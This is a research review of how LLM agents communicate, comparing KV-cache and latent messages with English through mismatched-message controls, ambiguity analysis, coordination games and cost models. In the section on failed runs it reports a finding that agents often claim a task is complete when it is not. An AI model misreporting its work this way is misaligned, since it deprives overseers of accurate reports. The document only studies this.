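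KVComm also passes caches between agents, but only from selected layers. It runs calibration examples, measures how much the receiver attends to each layer's entries, and keeps the layers that score highest.

Cache-to-Cache, by Fu and colleagues, connects two different models that read the same question. A trained network called a fuser converts the sender's cache for that question into the shape of the receiver's cache and blends the two, and learned gates determine the layers where this happens. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the released fuser with a 0.5-billion-parameter sender and a 0.6-billion-parameter receiver. It raised the receiver's accuracy by 12.29 points on MMLU-Redux (a test of general knowledge), 13.40 on OpenBookQA and 15.44 on ARC-Challenge.

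On ARC-Challenge, the sender alone scored 39.76% and the receiver alone 39.08%, but together they scored a surprising 54.52%. Complementary knowledge might explain the gain, but training the fuser might also have made the receiver better at this kind of test, regardless of what the sender sent.

### Replacing the message with one about another problem

The mismatched-message control distinguishes between these explanations. The receiver gets a message that the same sender produced in the same way for a different problem. If accuracy stays the same, the gain did not come from the message's information about the current problem.

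Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu built their July 2026 study, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, around this control. They ran LatentMAS on two Qwen3 models and gave the receiver one of four things: no message, the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about another problem of similar length, or a message that the receiver had generated for itself with the same amount of computation. They defined five measures:

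| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message with a fact about the sender, mainly whether the sender's own answer was correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's output probabilities with the current message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's output probabilities with the current message and with another problem's |
| Content-attributable gain | The receiver's accuracy with the current message and with another problem's |
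| Self-substitution gap | The receiver's accuracy with the sender's message and with its own |

The content-attributable gain splits the total effect of a message into two parts. If *U* is accuracy, then

*U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)]*

The first bracket is what a message does even when it concerns the wrong problem, and the second is what the right content adds.

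On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, messages raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.00 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points, so the right content added 6.67. The test had 60 problems, so the team solved nine more with the right message and, on average, five more with a message about a different problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, messages raised accuracy by 10.00 points. A message about a different problem accounted for 8.13 of those points and the right content for 1.88, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

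On GSM8K, the messages lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 1.00 point overall, but this small change combined two larger, opposing effects. A message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17. That content may not have required a second agent, because the receiver scored 2.00 points higher with a message it had generated itself, though that difference could be chance. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own.

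Zhang and Emu also found that a large shift in the receiver's first-token probabilities did not predict a gain in accuracy, so a message can change what a model writes without making it more accurate.

The MATH-500 results come from two small runs, one on 60 problems and one on 40, and the 95% interval for the 6.67 points is 0.42 to 12.50. The results show convincingly that a total gain can hide very different causes, but the exact split could easily change in a larger test.

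### Facts that only the sender has

If a mismatched message makes no difference, the channel may not carry content, or the receiver may not have needed the content. Cheng, Das and Ramnath separated these cases in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026) by also varying what the receiver knew.

They first audited LatentMAS on a task where the receiver needed information from the sender. The sender read a list of four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question asking which of four names went with a given word. The software made up new strings for every example, so no model could have learned them in training.

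With the true cache, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read a list in the same format that didn't contain the answer, the receiver got between 23% and 25% right, about the same as guessing. When it received the cache from another example, it got only about 11% right because it used the wrong list. About 64% of its answers would have been correct for that other example. With a cache filled with zeros, it got about 2% right.

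The result held for four more models. Qwen3 at 4 and 14 billion parameters and Microsoft's phi-4 scored at least 498 out of 500 with the true cache, and Mistral-Nemo scored 84 to 86%. The result also held when the researchers wrote the facts as a short prose paragraph. A KV cache can evidently carry exact information, and a receiver that needs it will use it.

Plain text did about as well as the cache for two of the models. When Cheng and colleagues put the sender's facts directly into the receiver's prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model again answered every question correctly. The 4-billion-parameter model got 492 to 494 right with text and 498 or 499 with the cache. Mistral-Nemo did clearly better with text, getting at least 499 right, compared with 420 to 431 with the cache.

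Cheng and colleagues decline to treat the results as a comparison of text and caches, because the text condition changes both the receiver's information and the wording of its final prompt, and either could explain a difference in scores. They included the text condition only to confirm that a receiver with the facts can do the task. The researchers also copied the sender's source material instead of having the sender write a message. If both methods score close to 100%, the test can't show which is better. The results do show that four short lines of text were enough for this task, so the cache's much larger capacity wasn't necessary.

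Part of the cache may have served as a copy of that text. LatentMAS has a setting that discards the entries for earlier prompts and passes on only the most recent wordless steps. With it, the receiver's accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the cache came from the right example or the wrong one. This suggests that the receiver had been looking up facts in the sender's stored prompt, which is closer to forwarding a document than to sharing thoughts. However, Cheng and colleagues caution that only about 19% of the outputs contained a readable answer, so the setting may simply have stopped the receiver from working properly.

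When the receiver had the facts in its own prompt, it still scored 500 out of 500 with a cache from another example.

### Questions the receiver can answer alone

Cheng and colleagues then ran tests on ordinary benchmarks, where every agent sees the question, using 500 questions each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA (medical exam questions). The receiver got the true cache for the question, another question's cache, a cache of zeros, or random numbers with the same mean and spread as the true cache. They ran each condition five times.

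Failing to find a difference proves little, because a noisy experiment will often miss one. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a given size or larger in either direction. They set the size at 2.8 points before seeing the results, because Zou and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.8% for LatentMAS over a text team.

In all seven combinations of task and Qwen3 model, scores with the true cache and with another question's cache differed by less than 2.8 points. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.68% with either cache. The true cache had a detectable advantage in only one combination, 1.52 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Mistral-Nemo showed no detectable advantage from the true cache, but the data were not precise enough to rule out a difference of 2.8 points.

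Replacing the cache with random numbers cut the Qwen3 models' accuracy to nearly zero, so the receiver was not ignoring it. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, however, these models did about as well or better with a cache of zeros, so they did not need the sender's cache. On all three benchmarks, accuracy was hardly higher with a cache about the right question than with one about another question.

On MedQA, a cache from another question helped almost as much as the right one. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.20% with no cache, 74.80% with another question's cache and 75.20% with the right one, so only 0.4 points of the 11-point gain depended on the question. Much of the rest may have come from formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 answers were in a form that the scoring program could not read, compared with 34 when the receiver had the right cache. On ARC-Challenge, either cache lowered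 the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 95.64% to about 88%.

Most of these questions came from public training sets, and models that have memorized the answers need less help. The researchers repeated the GSM8K comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 questions from the official test set, and the score was 0.64 points lower with the true cache than with a mismatched one.

This is compatible with the 6.67 points that Zhang and Emu found on MATH-500, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues did not test. The competition problems in MATH-500 are harder, so a receiver may gain more from a partner's work. On GSM8K, both studies found that the right content helped the 4-billion-parameter model. Their estimates of 5.17 and 1.52 points are far apart, and the smaller one comes from much more data.

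Zou and colleagues had found that text did worse than caches, but their experiment used only the last 128 tokens of the sender's text. Cheng and colleagues point out that a team using full text beat one using the shortened text on every task, for instance by 92.3% to 85.5% on GSM8K. The poor result for text in the earlier experiment therefore reflects cutting messages short more than using words.

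### KVComm and Cache-to-Cache under the same test

Cheng and colleagues also gave the invented facts to two other systems. In all three systems, the receiver was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. LatentMAS and KVComm used the same model for the sender, while Cache-to-Cache used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 500, with the lowest and highest of three runs.

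| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cache | 500 | 153–165 | 114–117 |
| Another example's cache | 53–60 | 111–117 | 104–126 |
| Cache from a list without the answer | 117–126 | 106–127 | 99–113 |
| Cache of zeros | 8–11 | 119–126 | 26–35 |
| The facts as text | 500 | 499 | 498–500 |

KVComm transferred some of the content. In every run, the receiver scored 7 to 11 points higher with the right cache than with the wrong one, which is about a tenth of the effect in LatentMAS. KVComm sent the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers, and the researchers had chosen those layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped.

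Tests of Cache-to-Cache detected no transfer of content. The receiver did slightly better with the right cache than with the wrong one in two runs, and slightly worse in the third. The result was similar when the facts were written as prose, which should have been closer to the fuser's training data.

Cheng and colleagues tested only one pair of models. Fu and colleagues' main results use a much smaller receiver, and Cheng and colleagues say they are not calling those results artifacts. However, Wu and colleagues ran a similar swap with the small models, where Cache-to-Cache had raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Sending the receiver a message about a different question changed its accuracy by less than half a point on each of the three benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 54.52% with the right message and 54.10% with the wrong one.

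Wu and colleagues also averaged the fuser's output over several wrong messages, which leaves only what the fuser contributes regardless of the question. With this averaged output, the receiver kept 93 to 96% of its accuracy. This supports the suspicion that the two weak models had improved mainly because of the fuser's training.

A better sender improves a system like this only slightly. When Wu and colleagues replaced a 0.6-billion-parameter sender with larger ones, up to 8 billion parameters, the senders' own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, but the whole system's accuracy rose by only 3.54 points.

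### Receivers that learn to depend on the message

Some trained systems do pass the swap test. With Interlat's 7-billion-parameter receiver, replacing the right message with one from a different task lowered success from 70.48% to 61.43% on familiar tasks and from 65.42% to 61.94% on unfamiliar ones. Success with the wrong message was slightly lower than with no message in both cases. The 0.5-billion-parameter receiver lost about 8 points on familiar tasks and 10 on unfamiliar ones.

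Interlat's training partly explains this sensitivity, because one term in the objective rewards the receiver for producing different outputs with matched and mismatched messages. The receiver abruptly began to distinguish between them after roughly 2,000 steps. When the researchers removed the reward term, success on familiar tasks fell to 58.81%, and they concluded that the receiver had learned to ignore the messages. So the swap test shows that Interlat's receiver uses the content, but not that a receiver would do so without that term.

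*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* also tests Interlat with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance as real messages. On unfamiliar tasks, the 7-billion-parameter receiver completed 64.93% with the random vectors and 65.42% with real messages. On familiar tasks, it completed nearly five percentage points more with real messages. The evidence that the receiver uses the content is therefore good for familiar tasks but weak for unfamiliar ones, at least with this model.

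Wu and colleagues designed Draft-KV to give the receiver more useful content. The sender writes a draft answer, and the software then takes only the draft's KV cache entries, converts them with linear maps, and lets the receiver attend to them through a separate attention branch. Both models stay fixed, and only 1.05 million parameters need training, 348 times fewer than in Cache-to-Cache.

Draft-KV trains the receiver in three stages. The receiver first learns to reproduce a text from its cache entries, then to answer questions using the sender's draft, and finally to answer multiple-choice questions, with a penalty for doing worse with a mismatched message than with none. Interlat does nearly the opposite by rewarding the receiver for reacting to a mismatched message.

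Draft-KV scored 78.04% on MMLU-Redux with an 8-billion-parameter sender and a 0.5-billion-parameter receiver. Alone, the sender scored 75.04% and the receiver scored 37.45%. The receiver scored 36.40% when it was given messages about other questions, so practically all of its gain depended on the messages' content.

One variation explains much of the difference from Cache-to-Cache. Wu and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter sender and sent the cache entries for the question instead of the draft. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 83.53% to 49.83%, and the advantage of the right message over the wrong one shrank from 45.90 points to 0.17. The receiver had already read the question, so another model's reading of it added almost nothing, whereas the draft contained the result of work that the receiver could not do as well itself. This can't fully explain Cache-to-Cache, which also failed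 to deliver the invented facts when the receiver had no other way to learn them.

When Wu and colleagues gave the receiver the same draft as text, it scored 72.05% on MMLU-Redux, six points lower than with Draft-KV. Text did worse in 33 of 35 such comparisons. They conclude that the cache entries preserve information that the words lose. Their results are the best evidence here for that claim, but the comparison was uneven. Draft-KV's connection was trained in three stages, including on science questions, while a very small model had to interpret the written draft with no special training. A fair test would train the receiver to use written drafts too.

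Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found a similar dependence on content in diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly masked text instead of writing from left to right. They gave each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and trained a small adapter to send four vectors of 128 numbers each. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages about another question. They have not yet compared this method with sending text.

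The timing of the messages also mattered. A single message just before the final answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, better than four rounds of exchange. In another task, one agent knew which entry to look up and the other had the table. A single late message was nearly useless there, with 10.8% accuracy, while a request followed by a reply gave 100%.

### Sending less of the cache

In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed all but one layer of the sender's cache, which should do harm if the receiver benefited from everything in it. To choose the layer, their system, KITE, first runs the receiver with the full cache and records its hidden states. It then repeats the run once for each layer, supplying only that layer's cache and forcing the receiver to produce the same tokens. From then on, agents share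 only the layer whose run stayed closest to the original.

KITE sent 28 to 36 times less data than full LatentMAS and ran up to three times as fast. Accuracy did not fall, and in the best case it was 23.3 points higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using a single layer filters out distracting information. But KITE also changes how the agents think between messages, because the wordless steps start at the chosen layer and skip the earlier ones. Some of the improvement may come from this change rather than from sending less data.

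Full LatentMAS can also be a weak baseline. Cheng and colleagues found that its caches lowered one model's accuracy on science questions by 7 points. They could not get coherent output from LatentMAS with Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models in the KITE tests.

KITE did well with one layer while KVComm did poorly with 11, which may be because their tests differed. The KITE benchmarks gave every agent the question, while the KVComm test required the receiver to learn invented facts it couldn't otherwise know. A receiver that can solve a problem alone loses little when compression removes information. Measuring how much information one layer carries would require running KITE on the invented facts.

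More cautious compression has had mixed results. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026) dropped about 10% of the cache positions in LatentMAS, chosen by relevance and by how much they repeated their neighbors. Accuracy stayed the same on two benchmarks, fell by one point on three, and fell from 89% to 83% on a programming benchmark. With 100 questions per benchmark, even the six-point drop could be due to chance, but code may well depend on details that a general compression rule discards.

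In some newer models, the KV cache holds only part of the internal state. Qwen3.5, for example, combines ordinary attention layers with layers that have no KV cache and instead summarize earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Liao and colleagues passed both kinds of state between agents. Their agents wrote 53 to 80% fewer tokens and ran 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast as teams that communicated in text. Accuracy ranged from ten points higher than the text teams on one programming benchmark to four points lower on MedQA.

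Their measurements also show how far a channel's capacity can exceed its use. On a set of easy science questions, the full LatentMAS cache averaged 144 megabytes per question, while choosing one of four answers takes two bits. In these experiments, a message helped when the sender had something the receiver lacked, such as a private fact or a better answer, and the receiver could read it. Four small vectors were enough when both conditions held, and a complete cache added almost nothing when the receiver could manage alone. The bandwidth argument would instead predict that larger messages help more.

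None of these tests settles whether a latent message can convey doubt that the sender fails to put into words. The invented facts were definite, and Draft-KV's sender had already committed to a draft. Interlat provides the closest evidence. Its trained, compressed messages left more probability on alternatives to the leading token than untrained ones did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the sender keeps several plans open. But those probabilities also reflect indecision about wording, and the researchers did not test whether the receiver acted on the alternatives.

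## Ambiguity: whether agents miscoordinate because English is unclear

A receiver can misread a message even when it contains everything the receiver needs. Zhou and colleagues call natural language intrinsically ambiguous. They argue that human conversation tolerates loose meanings and often makes use of them, but that agents have to transmit exact states, keep to their roles and make their intentions explicit. Liu makes a similar point about agents that differ in background knowledge or terminology, and expects latent messages to avoid such mismatches because they "operate on the agents' own representational manifolds".

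People use "ambiguity" to describe at least four different problems, and whether a more exact medium would help depends on which one has occurred.

### Four problems called ambiguity

A phrase can have two meanings. Suppose the planner in the online shop writes "Drop the payments table." In a database, dropping a table deletes it and its data, but the planner may only want the table left out of a weekly report. A more exact medium, such as a structured message whose action field accepts only `delete_table` or `omit_from_report`, would keep the coder from confusing the two, and so would a longer English sentence.

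A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Retry if the bank is slow" leaves open whether slow means two seconds or thirty. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), which discusses using language models to write the reward functions that agents train on, gives the example "agents should cooperate". This could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and different models may turn it into different rewards. A format can require a number of seconds, but a planner that never settled on a threshold will make one up. A latent message also can't supply a decision the planner hasn't made.

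An instruction can also be clear but incomplete. "Add the retry to the checkout code" is enough if the shop has one checkout, but not if the coder finds separate code for the website and the app. Liu's examples of under-specified references, "the previous step" and "that approach", have the same problem. A required field solves it only if the format's designer foresaw what the coder would need. Passing on the planner's KV cache or the bug report itself works in more cases.

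Finally, a signal can be exact and still have no agreed meaning. A coding agent from one company finishes a file and sends `{"status": 1}`. A testing agent from another company takes 1 to mean "in progress" and waits. Greater precision would not help, because the agents have not agreed on what 1 means. Formal agent languages fix meanings in advance, and agents that work together for long enough can develop their own conventions. Latent messages make this problem worse between different models, which need a trained converter. Liu's claim about avoiding mismatched meanings therefore holds at most for copies of one model.

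### When ambiguity is efficient

Linguists have also argued about whether ambiguity is a flaw in human language. Noam Chomsky once cited it as evidence that language is not well designed for preventing misunderstanding. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) reply in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient communication system will look ambiguous, provided that listeners can infer some of the meaning from context.

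Let *M* be the meaning a speaker intends and *C* the context. The entropy *H[M]* is the average number of bits needed to identify the meaning with no context, and *H[M | C]* is the number needed by someone who knows the context. If the context is informative, then

*H[M] > H[M | C]*

An efficient speaker sends only *H[M | C]* bits, because the listener gets the rest from context. But Shannon's source coding theorem implies that a message that short can't reliably identify the meaning for anyone who lacks the context, so it will look ambiguous to them.

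For example, suppose the planner chooses from 16 equally likely instructions, so identifying one takes four bits. If the coder already knows that the job concerns payments, and only four of the instructions do, two bits are enough. An instruction that anyone could understand without that context would need all four bits, two of which would repeat what the coder already knows.

Their other argument is that some words are easier to use than others, and ambiguity lets speakers reuse the easy ones. Pilots give up some of that ease for clarity when they say "Bravo" for "B", because "Bravo" takes longer to say but is harder to mishear. Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent word forms tend to have more meanings in English, German and Dutch, as their account predicts.

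They defend ambiguity only when the context supplies what the message leaves out. Otherwise, the message is inadequate. They also assume that speaker and listener have very similar coding schemes and can use the context equally well, and that working out the intended meaning takes little effort.

Two agents running the same model meet the first condition better than any two people could. Agents running different models meet it less well. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded differently to the same prompts. This is a fair objection to relying on English between different models, but their internal states differ even more than their use of words does.

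Within a team, shared context is the weaker point. A planner that has read a bug report can easily write a phrase that is unclear to a coder that hasn't. The efficiency account predicts misunderstandings in such cases, and to prevent them the planner has to notice what the coder doesn't know.

Piantadosi and colleagues quote the linguist Stephen Levinson's rule that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". Language models also read faster than they write, but an agent loses this advantage if it reasons at length about what its partner meant.

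### What went wrong in failed runs

Zhou and colleagues cite a study of failed agent teams as part of their evidence against natural language. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators, and distinguished 14 types of failure. About 44% of the failures came from system design problems, such as agents repeating finished steps or failing to recognize when to stop, 32% from misalignment between agents, and 24% from missing or faulty checks. Failing to ask for clarification, the type closest to ambiguity, made up 6.8% of the failures.

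An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, called its first category "specification ambiguities and misalignment". A specification is what users and developers tell the agents to do, so the label is only weak evidence that ambiguous messages between agents are a leading cause of failure.

Clearer specifications did not always help either. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents, for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day. ChatDev produced a game with a fixed word list, and did so again even when they explicitly ruled one out.

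In another case from Cemri and colleagues, an agent that handled a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. The problem was an omission that a single English sentence would have fixed. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better message protocols are often not enough, because agents fail to work out what information the others need. Clearer roles and an additional check on the finished work both raised success rates.

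Zhou and colleagues cite the study for a different finding, that agents often report a task as complete when they haven't done it. A sentence like "I have added the retry" is clear even when it is false. The error is the agent's, and the agent could make the same false claim in an exact data format.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern after applying the classification to teams of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents at later stages committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Only a third case, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, resembles a misunderstanding about meaning, and it does not fit that category well.

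The percentages in such studies are rough. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same team answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, and their diagnoses of the detailed causes still differed.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work together when they can message each other freely in English. It contains 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same code. The features are compatible but usually touch overlapping lines. Each agent sees only its own assignment and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

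Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Letting the agents send messages reduced conflicts in the merged code but did not raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that many messages were vague, badly timed or inaccurate. Agents also broke promises they had made clearly, and held false beliefs about what their partners were doing. Vagueness is a problem of wording, so it gives some support to Zhou and colleagues, but the other faults would remain in a different medium. The experiment did not compare English with another medium, and both models date from 2025.

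### Focal points

One way to separate conventions from wording is to stop the agents from talking. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating. If two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, random picks would match 1% of the time. People do far better than that because they choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100, which Schelling called focal points.

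Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with a coordination index:

`CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))`

Here *n* is the number of players, *m_j* is the number who chose option *j*, and the sum runs over the options. The index is the probability that two players picked at random chose the same option. If six of ten players choose one option and four choose another, the index is 42/90, or about 0.47. The researchers multiply it by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 regardless of that number.

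When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on subtle cultural associations. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on the list, even though the order had been shuffled. A brief English instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans changed which answers the models treated as obvious and raised their agreement to the human level or above.

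A game can also have more than one focal point. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game in which two agents must choose the same lever. One lever has a slightly higher payoff than the rest (1.01), and another is marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would work if both agents followed it.

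### The Cat and Dog game

The same researchers' main example is a game with no focal point. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to name the animal. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall or end the game. They have no other way to communicate, and they share the reward.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
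| Removes the wall, at a cost of 5 | Names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

The light could mean "cat when on" or "dog when on", and both conventions work equally well. Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, the expected reward is

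10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Nothing favors either convention, so *p* is one half and the expected reward from using the light is 0. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so the light is the better choice only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her convention.

The agents were told they would play with independently developed partners, but many used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that it had no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then reasoned that light on should mean cat because an action usually corresponds to the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "the natural convention is 'light on = dog'" and guessed wrong, without considering the option of declining to guess.

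Some models had no convention. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games, but in only about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself. It apparently expected the copy to have the same idea of what was natural, although its own idea was inconsistent.

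These agents exchanged no English, and their light signal was exact. They miscoordinated because each was wrong about how its partner would read the signal. The researchers say they can't separate two possible causes: failing to recognise that no convention exists, and reasoning poorly about the partner.

The language used to describe the game did affect the agents. When the researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. It became more likely to end the game for a reward of 1, and translating the whole description into German strengthened this effect. The payoffs were identical in every version, so a consistent player would have behaved the same way each time. This is probably the best evidence here for Zhou and colleagues' worry, since two agents could read equivalent descriptions and act differently.

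Translation can also reverse a convention. The researchers tested agents that write a program to play both roles, and many of these programs relied on ordering. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so they matched cat with light on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched cat with light off. Alphabetical order would not lead agents working in different languages to the same match, because cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

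Newer models have not consistently improved. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, and Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 6 to 11% of the time, far less than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice against four different models, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had always relied on its own convention.

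The remedy that worked best was adding a short English instruction to both agents' prompts. The agents were to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and to test for this by asking whether a different, equivalent convention could replace it. The instruction does not mention cats, dogs or lights. The researchers tested four models in all 16 pairings as Alice and Bob, with five games per pairing. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the instruction, while every pair scored exactly 5 with it. Showing the agents examples of good coordination in other games was less reliable, with scores again ranging from −1 to 7.

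The same text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, agents can establish a convention early and use it for the remaining rounds. GPT-5.2, playing with itself, averaged 82.71 points without the text, but with it took the safe option every round and scored 50. For the agents that wrote programs, the text raised the average score for pairs of different models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46, but it helped in few of the other games.

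The text also requires the developers to agree on something beforehand. If they could agree on the game itself, adding the sentence "light on means cat" would let the agents earn 10 every time. That sentence would work equally well in German or JSON, as long as both agents had read it.

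## What English costs as a machine protocol

Using English adds overhead even when agents understand each other perfectly. The sender has to write the message, each receiver has to process it, and the message then takes up space in the receiver's context, the text that the model consults whenever it writes. Agents can often reduce this overhead while still writing text, so some of it comes from wordiness rather than from English.

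### The cost of one message

Liu estimates that the computation needed to write a message grows in proportion to

*L · T · d*

where *L* is the number of layers in the model, *T* is the number of tokens in the message and *d* is the length of a hidden state. Reading the message costs the receiver about the same, so sending it to one agent takes roughly twice as much computing as writing it. The formula omits multiplication by the model's weights, which grows with *d*², but that affects writing and reading alike and leaves the ratio unchanged.

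Suppose the planner from the online shop sends a 1,000-token report to five coders that run the same model. The planner processes 1,000 tokens to write the report and the coders process 5,000 to read it, so the total is six times the number needed for writing alone.

The sender still causes most of the delay because it writes one token at a time, which means running the model 1,000 times in succession. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 16 gigabytes of weights, and the processor has to fetch them from memory for each run. A coder reads the tokens in parallel, so it fetches the weights far fewer times, and the five coders can read simultaneously.

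The message then stays in each coder's context. Every time a coder uses a tool and resumes work, the model provider typically charges again for the earlier text, at a discount if the text is still in a cache. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, gives the input cost of one turn as

*C = p · ((1 − h) · old + new) + c · h · old*

where *old* and *new* are the numbers of earlier and newly added tokens, *p* is the normal price of an input token, *c* is the price of a cached one, and *h* is the probability that the earlier text is in the cache. For one OpenAI model in Lee's study, *c* is a tenth of *p*. If *h* is 0.9, rereading a token costs 0.19 times as much as reading it for the first time.

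Suppose each coder makes ten more calls and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The last column of the table gives the cost in units of one ordinary input token.

| Stage | Tokens processed | Price per token | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner writes the message | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Five coders read it | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| They reread it in ten more calls each | 50,000 | 0.19 | 9,500 |

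Rereading a message costs almost as much as writing it and reading it the first time combined. A shorter message saves money at every stage. Sending a KV cache avoids the cost of writing and first reading, but the cache still fills the receiver's context.

Latent messages can be repetitive too. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found considerable overlap between the latent messages of agents working on the same question. With three senders' messages merged into 64 vectors, a team ran on average 2.46 times as fast as with LatentMAS, at about the same accuracy.

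Moving internal states also takes time. Liu calculates that a latent message is faster only if

*t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject*

where *S* is the size of the message and *B* is the speed of the connection. The other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, convert the numbers for the receiver and insert them. The 144-megabyte caches described earlier would need over a second on a one-gigabit network, while 1,000 tokens of English take up only a few kilobytes. Between two agents on the same machine, the transfer time may be negligible.

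### Wordiness, word forms and the step into text

An agent that writes "Thanks for taking this on! As I mentioned, it might be worth retrying the payment call" wastes tokens on politeness, repetition and hedging. Telling the agent to be brief can remove most of those tokens. The remaining sentence still has ordinary English grammar and word forms, which shorthand or a data format might replace. Only a latent message avoids turning the agent's internal state into text.

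In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested shorter words and shorter messages separately. Their agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and played social media users. To shorten the words, they grouped synonyms and kept the shorter, more common ones, which removed at least 62% of the model's vocabulary. To shorten the messages, they started with ten sets of writing instructions and improved them over five rounds. In each round, they kept the instructions that produced short, expressive messages that fit the agent's assigned personality, and had a language model combine and vary them.

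Wordiness wasted more tokens than long words did in two simulations, one of how rumors spread and one about social movements. The restricted vocabulary made responses 2% longer in the first and 13% shorter in the second. The writing instructions shortened them by 24% and 30%. For example, agents wrote "I'm with you" instead of "I completely agree with you". They still matched the opinions of real users about as well as before.

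The agents' total token use, however, fell by only about 4% and 6%, because they spent far more tokens reading than writing.

In *Beyond Natural Language*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave two agents different parts of the text needed to answer a question, and told them to communicate in JSON, code or another structured format of their choice. They call the method AutoForm. When GPT-4 opened the conversation, the agents used 9 to 73% fewer tokens and their answers were as good or better. When the weaker GPT-3.5 opened it, the answers were worse in five of six comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often wrote too little or made up an answer.

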